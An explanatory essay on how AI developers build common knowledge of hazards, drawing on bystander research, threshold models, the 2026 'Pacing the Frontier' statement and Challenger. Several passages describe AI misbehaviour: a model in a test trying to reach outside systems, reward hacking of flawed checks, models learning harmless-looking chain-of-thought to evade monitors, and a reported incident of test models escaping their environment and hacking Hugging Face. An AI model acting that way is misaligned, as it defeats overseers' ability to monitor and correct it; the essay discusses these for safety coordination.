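# How AI developers build shared awareness of hazards before safeguards are needed

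## What is collective awareness of an AI hazard, and why build it early?

Collective awareness of an AI hazard exists when the people who could prevent a harm from AI know of the danger and know that the others know of it, so they can plan a response together. A field can lack this awareness even when many of its experts understand the danger, if none of them has told the others. The subject draws on philosophy, game theory, group psychology, and the safety practices of older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

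Collective awareness matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know which safety problems arose while they were building a model and how it performed on internal tests, and that much of this information stays inside the company. The leading developers also use internal systems more capable than any they have released. An engineer at one of these companies may therefore see a dangerous ability well before any regulator or rival could.

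### Hazards, warning signals and safeguards

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". Risk, by contrast, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm.

An engineer usually sees a warning signal, which is an observation, such as a test result or odd model behaviour, that suggests a serious harm is possible. Suppose a model doing a routine coding task in a closed test environment tries to reach a computer outside it. The attempt hurts nobody. The hazard is that a more capable model might succeed on a real network. The attempt is only weak evidence of that hazard, because a badly configured test could produce the same log entry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats such observations as a separate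 category in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Anomalies and near-misses often fall below the threshold at which a company must notify an authority, but they may still matter for safety, and the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits them better than mandatory reporting.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that prevents or limits harm. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a sandbox that isolates a model from outside systems, and a rule that two people must approve a release. Single safeguards fail often enough that Bengio and colleagues describe layering several, so that one can catch what another misses. Each layer takes time to design and test.

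### Three engineers and one anomaly

Ana, Ben and Chen work on the same model, and each has separately seen it do the same strange thing. Each has private knowledge, meaning they know what they saw but not what the other two saw. The three also have what philosophers call mutual knowledge, which means only that everyone knows the fact. This makes no difference to Ana, because she can't tell whether all three of them have seen the anomaly or only she has.

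Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows a thing. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, they all learn that the others know too.

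The higher levels of knowledge can affect what people do. Suppose the three engineers, Ana, Ben and Chen, want to delay the model's release, but a request will be taken seriously only if all three sign it. During the week, each pair talks in private, so each engineer learns that the other two know about the hazard. But Ana did not hear Ben and Chen talk, so she cannot be sure that Ben knows that Chen knows. If Ben thinks Chen is unaware of the hazard, he will expect the request to fail and will not sign. Ana can follow that reasoning, so she doesn't sign. A five-minute meeting of all three would have removed the doubt at every level.

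A puzzle in the same encyclopedia article shows how much an open statement can add, even when everyone already knows it is true. Two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped themselves clean. Everyone can already see a messy face, so nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once, so both wipe at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, it takes *k* rings. Without the announcement, nobody would ever wipe, because nobody could infer anything from another diner's failure to move. Similarly, in an office, Ana can infer very little from a colleague's silence until somebody has put the question to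 the whole team.

Nobody holds infinitely many levels of belief in mind, and the encyclopedia mentions weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, that fit real people better. A meeting or a published statement comes close enough for most purposes. A more serious problem is that common knowledge does not amount to agreement. The article retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both understand the situation perfectly, but neither helps the other, because the one whose corn ripens later expects no help once her neighbour's harvest is in. Companies that all know of a danger, and know that their rivals know, can also fail to cooperate.

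### The path of a warning

Between one engineer's observation and a safeguard across the industry lie four steps.

1. Someone notices. This fails if the test was too weak to bring out the behaviour, or if the engineer writes the result off as a bug.
2. The team discusses it. This fails under pluralistic ignorance, when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that the others do not.
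3. Other companies hear of it. This fails if the first company fears that disclosure will bring a penalty or a lawsuit, or will help a competitor.
4. The companies act together. This fails under racing dynamics, the pressure on each developer to cut caution because a rival may otherwise get ahead.

Most warnings have to pass through all four steps, though some enter late, for instance when an outside tester finds the problem and tells several companies at once. Losses compound from step to step. If each step worked four times in five (an invented figure), only about 41% of warnings would reach the end, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If three steps worked perfectly and the other worked one time in five, 20% would. Better detection inside a company therefore does little to warn others if the company doesn't share what it finds.

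Companies face the same problem as the three engineers. A developer that calls four rivals separately informs them all, but none of them knows what the other three have heard. If each is willing to take on the burden of a safeguard only when the rest do, four private calls may achieve less than one joint meeting.

### Why the timing matters

The main reason to start early is that agreeing on a safeguard and building it can take longer than the hazard takes to arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard is nine months away, that the companies need four months to agree, and that building the safeguard takes another six. Even if they start today, the safeguard will be ready in ten months, one month after the hazard arrives.

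| Course of action | Safeguard ready in | Compared with a hazard in month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree first, then build, starting today | month 10 | 1 month late |
| Wait three months for better evidence, then do the same | month 13 | 4 months late |
| Build while the talks go on | month 6 | 3 months early, if the talks do not change the design |
| Build at once under an agreement that already exists | month 6 | 3 months early |

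In practice, nobody knows when a hazard will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive in month 7, 9, 12 or 15, developers who start today and finish in month 10 will be ready in two of the four cases. If they wait three months to start, they will finish in month 13 and be ready in only one. With an agreement already in place, they would be ready in all four without building a safeguard sooner than necessary, so discussing the hazard early is well worth doing even when it isn't worth building the safeguard early.

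Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which those who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A safeguard against a danger that never comes will also have cost money and delayed useful products. These risks of acting early are greatest for expensive measures that are hard to undo. They are much smaller for discussion, or for a conditional promise that requires little until its condition is met. The recommendations in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also depend on the type of harm. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. For harms that build up slowly, it recommends sustained monitoring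 and early adjustment.

### Who is involved in December 2026

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese company belongs to it. People from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which train large models in China, contributed to the World Internet Conference document. The two groups of companies therefore have separate forums.

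Safety staff at each developer test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and monitor how they behave in use. They are the people most likely to encounter a warning signal. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents. They can observe several companies, but only as far as each company gives them access.

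Governments take part by testing models and making rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, examines frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes using that access to track whether models are becoming harder to oversee. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to disclose some information about risks. Information sharing means voluntarily exchanging knowledge about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities, whereas incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened.

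### Training, written reasoning and safety frameworks

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the correct continuation more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

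Engineers track a model's progress by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct piece a probability *p*, the error on that piece is −ln *p*. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower loss generally goes with greater ability, but engineers can't tell from the loss which abilities a model has gained. Some arise unexpectedly, and people find them only by testing.

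Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The training program rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. If the check covers only the result, a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the check instead of doing the task, which is a common source of odd behaviour.

Reinforcement learning has also produced models that write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this text can reveal what a model is doing. The first is the design of the transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. Information in a transformer moves forward through a fixed stack of layers and can return to earlier layers only through text the model has already written, so a long enough line of reasoning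 has to pass through that text. The second, weaker reason is that models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they do not need to.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or have a person review it. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from all the available evidence. Chain-of-thought monitorability covers only how well an overseer can tell this from the model's written reasoning.

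Training decisions can make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the text less like readable English, and new model designs might do much of their reasoning without text. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety, since the reasoning that matters may not appear in it. A developer that gives up readable reasoning for better performance loses a source of warning signs, and so do the others it might have shared them with.

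Safety frameworks connect signals of this kind to action. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, usually written as if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens security and restricts access. Some frameworks set an alert threshold below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare the safeguards. These commitments settle in advance how one company will respond to a warning, but they do not bind its rivals. As Bengio and colleagues observe, the frameworks also differ in the risks they cover and in where they set their thresholds, so the same test result could lead one developer to halt a release and another to take no action.

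## Why can many people be worried while nobody acts?

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen are in a meeting when a chart of their model's strange behaviour appears on the screen. Each is uneasy and glances at the other two, who look calm because they are also waiting to see how everyone else reacts. The meeting moves on, and all three leave less worried, although nobody has given them a reason to worry less.

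Pluralistic ignorance is hard to escape because each person may be reasoning well from a wrong assumption about silence. Say Ana starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the behaviour is dangerous (odds of 2 to 3). She assumes that Ben and Chen would recognise a real danger, that anyone who did would speak up four times in five, and that nobody raises false alarms. Each silence then multiplies her odds by 0.2, so two silences lower her estimate to about 3%. If worried engineers at her company speak up only one time in ten, each silence should multiply the odds by 0.9, which would leave her at 35%. She could have caught the mistake by noticing that she too was worried and hadn't spoken.

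### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how company affects people's response to a possible danger. While students filled in a questionnaire, the researchers let what looked like smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two other real subjects, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those with the actors, according to the summary in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*. Among the groups of three real subjects, someone reported it in three of the eight groups (38%). The other five groups stayed in the room even when the smoke made them cough.

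Any of the three members could have reported the smoke, but someone did in only 38% of the groups. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student alone (75%), and had decided independently, at least one person would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of the groups.

The students who stayed in the room without reporting the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They did not say they had suspected one and been too embarrassed to speak up. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Katja Grace (2021) quotes Latané and Darley's report of these accounts in an essay for the research group AI Impacts.

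If those accounts are even partly right, a confidential hotline would not have helped much. It lets an engineer report a danger she is too embarrassed to raise openly, but she will have nothing to report if she has already stopped worrying because her colleagues seemed calm. She needs to write down her reading of the test result before she sees how anyone else reacts.

In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley also found a delay among people who could not see each other. Students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and heard one of the speakers apparently have a seizure. They were slower to get help when they believed more people were listening. Because they had no calm faces to copy, the psychologists attributed the delay partly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will act. This can stop a warning even when everyone is certain of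 the danger. Ana may be sure that the anomaly matters but also sure that the safety team is already handling it. Making one named person responsible for anomalies would help her in that situation, but a poll of opinions would not.

### How well has the finding held up?

Later reviews still found the basic effect, but it was smaller and depended on more conditions. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people alone helped more often than those in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with fewer than 53% of those in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found an overall effect of −0.35, meaning that the presence of others lowered helping by roughly a third of a standard deviation. This is much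 smaller than a fall from 75% to 10%. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were ordinary subjects instead of actors told to do nothing.

The bystander effect also weakens when the danger is obvious. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2005 experiment in which participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied CCTV footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten of these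 conflicts.

A street fight is obvious to everyone who sees it, and one person stepping in may be enough to stop it. An odd line in a test log is more like the smoke, because it usually has an ordinary explanation. Delaying a model's release also tends to take more than one person, but engineers on a team know each other, which should make it easier to speak up. The percentages from 1968 are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI team would stay quiet, though the conditions that made people hesitate are common in AI development.

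Groups may also hesitate for good reasons. Grace points out that three people have three readings of the smoke, and if all three are "probably nothing", doing nothing may be the better judgement. Perhaps people on their own overreact. This is a fair point about disruptive responses such as evacuating a building or halting a training run. It is a much weaker defence of the students, because getting up to mention the smoke would have taken them a minute.

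### Will there ever be a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the smoke-filled room experiment to argue that no future event will make it socially safe to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. He observed that a fire alarm does make it socially safe to leave a building. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people leave anyway because the alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving won't look foolish.

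His main reason was that anyone can explain away a sign of progress. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess took less intelligence than they had thought. Even people close to a breakthrough misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. People outside the leading project know even less, and they tend to assume that because they don't know how to build something, nobody can build it soon.

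Yudkowsky also doubted that the confident forecasts of his day had much basis. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

He suggested that readers imagine believing that AGI has an even chance of arriving within some number of years, and then imagine that everyone else believes it too and agrees on what people should do about it. If acting feels much easier in the second case, uncertainty about the date wasn't the real reason for hesitating in the first. He concluded that people would keep feeling too uncertain to act until it was too late to help much, so they should act without waiting for the feeling to pass.

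Grace accepts that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious, but she disagrees about alarms. People often ignore them, and in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, subjects sitting among actors stayed seated while a fire alarm rang. When an alarm does empty a building, she thinks it is often because someone in authority will insist on people leaving, the noise is unbearable, or the alarm has woken people who had no idea there was a fire.

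She believes that people usually respond to danger by sharing impressions. One person asks whether anybody can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each remark commits the speaker to slightly more concern than the last, and if the evidence holds up, the group eventually acts. Her examples are the ozone layer and the early worries about recombinant DNA, where a few concerned scientists investigated and gradually persuaded others, without one moment that convinced everybody. If she is right, the lack of an alarm for AI is no special reason to despair or to leap into action. People should follow the evidence as it comes in and allow for their own and others' tendency to look relaxed.

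*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* reports an experiment at Brown University in which 150 people did a dull picture-matching task. Ten minutes in, a fire alarm went off. Fifty participants were alone, fifty stood beside someone who glanced at the alarm and kept working, and fifty stood beside someone who looked at it and walked out. Half of each group did this in a virtual copy of the room, where the responses were weaker.

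| Companion | Left, out of 50 | Left in the real room, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 |
| Ignored the alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Walked out | 38 | 23 |

The totals come from *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, and the real-room figures follow from the odds ratios it reports. Everyone in the room could hear the alarm and could tell that their companion heard it too, but this did almost nothing to get people to leave when their companion ignored it. Seeing one person leave had a much larger effect. Grace therefore seems right that a loud public signal doesn't reliably get people to act when those around them don't, and that somebody going first can.

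Grace's examples show that concern can build without an alarm, but they don't show that it builds fast enough. One of her examples is climate change, where people are still divided over how much to do after decades of accumulating evidence. A slow process may be good enough for a hazard that takes forty years to develop, but not for one that is nine months away. Grace partly concedes this when she says the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". Her essay works better as a description of how people come to act than as a reason to expect they will act in time.

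One of her observations is useful whichever of them is right. Somebody has to build a fire alarm, and people write evacuation rules long before any fire, when nobody can accuse them of panicking. A safety framework can likewise let an engineer call for a review without looking frightened. If the company has already decided that a certain test score triggers a review, the engineer can call for one because the rule requires it.

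### How one person can decide what a hundred do

Grace describes how one person leaving a building makes it easier for the next to follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had formalized this idea in 1978. In his model, each member of a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

A company might have 100 worried engineers who each speak up only after a certain number of colleagues have. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the engineer with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the engineer with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

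The result changes if one engineer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because of a new mortgage. The engineer with threshold 0 still speaks, but everyone else now wants at least two others to go first, so nobody else ever speaks.

Let N(r) be the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. If r people have spoken, N(r) people are willing to speak, so the process stops as soon as N(r) equals r.

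| Already speaking (r) | Willing to speak in the first company, N(r) | Willing to speak in the second company, N(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, so it stops |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first company and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between them. Yet one company is in open revolt, while only one person in the other complains. The number of people who speak up can therefore be very poor evidence of how many are worried.

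The second company is also much closer to having everyone speak up than it looks. In the table, only one person speaks, but the number would rise to 100 if one more did, perhaps a visiting researcher or a manager who says she has the same concern. This is why small changes in how a company asks for opinions can be worth attention.

An anonymous poll changes what people believe about each other. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers are worried and each of them thinks that only 20 are. Once everyone has seen the result, those who were holding back because they thought few others were worried no longer have a reason to. The result has to go to everybody at once, since telling each engineer privately would not make it common knowledge. Even a published poll doesn't protect an engineer who fears her manager and wants 40 named colleagues to speak up with her. The poll may also show that only five people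 share her concern, in which case the silence was evidence of how few were worried.

The poll should ask respondents whether they are worried and what share of their colleagues they think are. Pluralistic ignorance is the gap between the share who are worried (the 60) and the share respondents think are worried (the 20). Surveys that ask researchers only for their own opinion can't detect it. Grace, for example, cites a finding that the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance of AI destroying the world or doing something equally bad. A worried researcher can learn from this that others share her worry, but not whether her colleagues already knew that.

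Going round the table also helps because nobody has to volunteer. When the chair asks each engineer to name the most worrying result of the week, an engineer who names one is just answering the question. But the first to answer still has no visible support, and everyone after that has heard what the others said. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s showed that people often go along with a group's wrong answer even when the right one is in front of them. It is better to have everyone write an answer before anyone talks, then read all the answers out. Writing first also preserves the kind of private first impression that the students in the smoke-filled room seem to have lost.

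For a public statement, the organisers can arrange things so that nobody has to go first. They collect private promises of the form "I will sign if at least this many others do" and publish only the largest set of names for which every promise holds. In the second company that set is all 100 engineers, because each would be signing with 99 others and nobody asked for more than 99. The engineer with the mortgage no longer blocks anyone. If the 30 people with the highest thresholds refuse to sign, the other 70 still can, because the most cautious of them wanted 69 others. If the attempt fails, nobody else needs to know who was willing, provided the organisers keep the promises secret.

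Granovetter's model counts every voice equally, although a chief scientist's name presumably moves more people than a new recruit's. It also applies just as well to a groundless scare. Polls and joint signatures show what people think, but somebody still has to check whether they are right.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to create technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means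 controlling the speed of development across the whole field.

The 1,134 AI staff asked the US for a way to pace AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes this clear, but much of the coverage blurred the distinction. A CNN report on ABC7 San Francisco has the error in its headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

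*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on its first day. With so many names appearing together, hardly anyone had to be seen going first. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and, from Google, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety. The count had reached 1,171 by 29 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that it passed 1,200 the same day. By 19 September, a later copy listed 1,386.

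John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Before July, a researcher at Meta might have suspected that OpenAI's chief scientist shared this concern. Afterwards, she knew that he did, and he could assume that she knew.

It is less clear how much the signers agree on. In their personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan for how to do it. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the wording is deliberately vague and praises it for letting people with very different fears sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence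 Research Institute (MIRI), whose criticism Zvi reprints, thinks the signers weakened the wording too much to get more signatures. He suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signers have human extinction in mind. In Granovetter's terms, softer wording lowers everyone's threshold for signing, but it also limits the common knowledge to what that wording says.

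The statement doesn't measure staff opinion either. Zvi cites a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on 28 July with staff numbers from LinkedIn. He found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about 4% of all staff combined. Many of the other 96% do jobs far from model development and may never have considered the question. Some surely disagree, and others may agree but have thresholds for signing that haven't been met. The signature count doesn't show how many people are in each group.

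Still, the list surprised people who follow the field closely. Zvi took it as strong evidence that support for such measures was greater than he had thought, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities, largely because of it. Their surprise suggests that many insiders had kept their worries from outsiders. It is harder to say whether they had also kept them from each other.

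### Comparison with the statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including eminent academics, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not, and no leading developer paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed this statement, which committed them to very little because it included no request for particular action.

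The 2026 signers were insiders, like many who signed the extinction statement, and they made a specific request, as the pause letter did. They asked for preparation, so an employee could sign without claiming that the danger had arrived or calling on her own employer to stop work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught us little about aligning dangerous systems. Amodei compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's models would be worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument against pausing in 2023, but not against starting then to build the tools for a later pause. Governments can work out how to verify an agreement while models are still weak, and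 if they had begun in 2023, the signers of 2026 might have had less to ask for.

### Objections to the statement

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the opposite side from his chief scientist. Semafor reports that he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* against restricting "superintelligence" to a few institutions and expressed surprise at how much doom there was in the discussion. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August he said the biggest risk from AI was a single entity having too much control. He also said that Meta would release the weights of new models for anyone to use, and that its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

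The danger Zuckerberg describes is real, and a badly designed pacing scheme could make it worse by leaving a few approved companies in charge of the technology. But an unrestrained race can also end with one company far ahead, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to particular pacing schemes than to having the option to slow down. Released weights do make any such scheme harder to carry out, because developers can't slow work on a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

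Other critics suspected the signers' motives. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, found that critics most often complained that the employees wanted government to do something they could do themselves. The technology executive Steven Sinofsky parodied them with "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". The signers argue in the statement that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. That is a good answer for a company but a weaker one for an individual, who could resign or move to safety work, although one engineer's departure would barely change the speed of the field.

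According to The AI Daily Brief, the policy analyst Adam Thierer was outraged that the two leading American AI companies wanted Washington to promote worldwide limits on an entire industry. Leading companies stand to gain from rules that keep others from catching up, and many of the signers presumably own shares in those companies. The statement contains no rule that could favour anyone, so readers can't tell from its text whether the companies are seeking that advantage, as Thierer suspects. The design of an actual scheme would be better evidence. A licence that only a rich company could afford would support his suspicion, whereas a limit on the most capable models would bind the signers' own employers first.

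### What followed

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within a day. Anthropic supported it outright, while OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when ABC7 San Francisco published the story.

The timing makes it hard to know how much the statement itself achieved. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had broken out of their environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Discussing that incident on the day of the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. The incident may be the closest thing to a fire alarm that the field has had, but it did not produce agreement, as Zuckerberg's response showed.

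By mid-September, Gibson (2026) was reporting in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that a call for a global slowdown was gaining support among the heads of large AI companies. Amodei's essay prompted the article. The essay borrows the statement's title, but in it Amodei goes beyond the statement's request and argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities now. He says he changed his mind because of the recent acceleration of AI research by AI and the Hugging Face incident. He does not cite the statement as a reason, though he had learned from it which senior people at rival companies might be receptive.

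In the essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to what employees have, without waiting for other companies to do the same. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wants governments to seek a global arrangement. Both were still proposals when he published the essay.

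## How does a warning travel inside an AI company, and where does it stop?

*Pacing the Frontier* addressed a government about a whole industry. An engineer like Ana usually has only one strange test result and must decide whether to mention it to her manager, who must then decide whether to do anything.

People who notice a problem often say nothing. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Some feared that colleagues would see them as complainers, and others thought speaking up would change nothing. A kind manager can ease the fear, but people will go on thinking it is futile to speak up until they see the company act on what they report.

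James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in 2011 that employees also follow unspoken rules about when they may speak up, such as not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. This rule is especially harmful for AI hazards because the early signs are nearly always weak. An engineer who waits until she can prove that a model is dangerous loses months when her colleagues could have helped her find out whether it is.

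### Psychological safety

Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, is best known for her work on psychological safety. A team has it when its members share a belief that nobody will punish or embarrass them for admitting a mistake, asking a basic question or voicing a doubt. She came to the idea through an unexpected result.

In a study published in 1996, Edmondson looked at medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Over six months, investigators identified errors from patients' charts and staff reports, and staff answered a questionnaire about how well their unit worked. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher error rates, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest. She then sent in an assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire scores. He watched the units, interviewed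 staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates.

Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more. Eight units are too few to prove this, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. But if, hypothetically, one unit made 20 errors a month and reported 16, while another made 40 and reported 4, a manager who relied on the reports would praise the wrong unit. An AI developer that rewarded teams for low anomaly counts would make the same mistake, and would also teach its staff not to report anomalies.

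Edmondson tested the idea more directly in 1999 with 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as asking for feedback and talking about errors, and this learning accounted for their better performance. A 2017 review by Lance Frazier and colleagues, covering 136 samples, found the same general pattern. But most of this evidence comes from surveys, and a team may feel safe partly because it is doing well.

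Openness within a team also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside it will act. For example, engineers voiced their worries about the space shuttle Challenger before it launched, but the launch went ahead.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the launch decision, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept a fault that their own design did not allow. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

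Hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage, decided that the seal had enough margin to tolerate it, and approved the next flight. When damage turned up again, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted. When it was worse, they did more analysis and accepted that too. Each shuttle that came home seemed to confirm their judgement. The engineers followed the review procedure, each review ended in approval, and Vaughan found no moment when anyone knowingly broke the rules.

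On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to fly with the joints colder than 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers talked privately, then recommended launching. The NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

The evidence looked weak partly because the engineers and managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights were in both warm and cool weather, so temperature did not seem to matter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 19°C (66°F) or above, and on all 4 of the flights at 17°C (63°F) or below. If damage had struck seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that it would have included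 the four coldest is about 0.3%. NASA and Thiokol already had the data for a much stronger warning, but they had reviewed the damage flight by flight.

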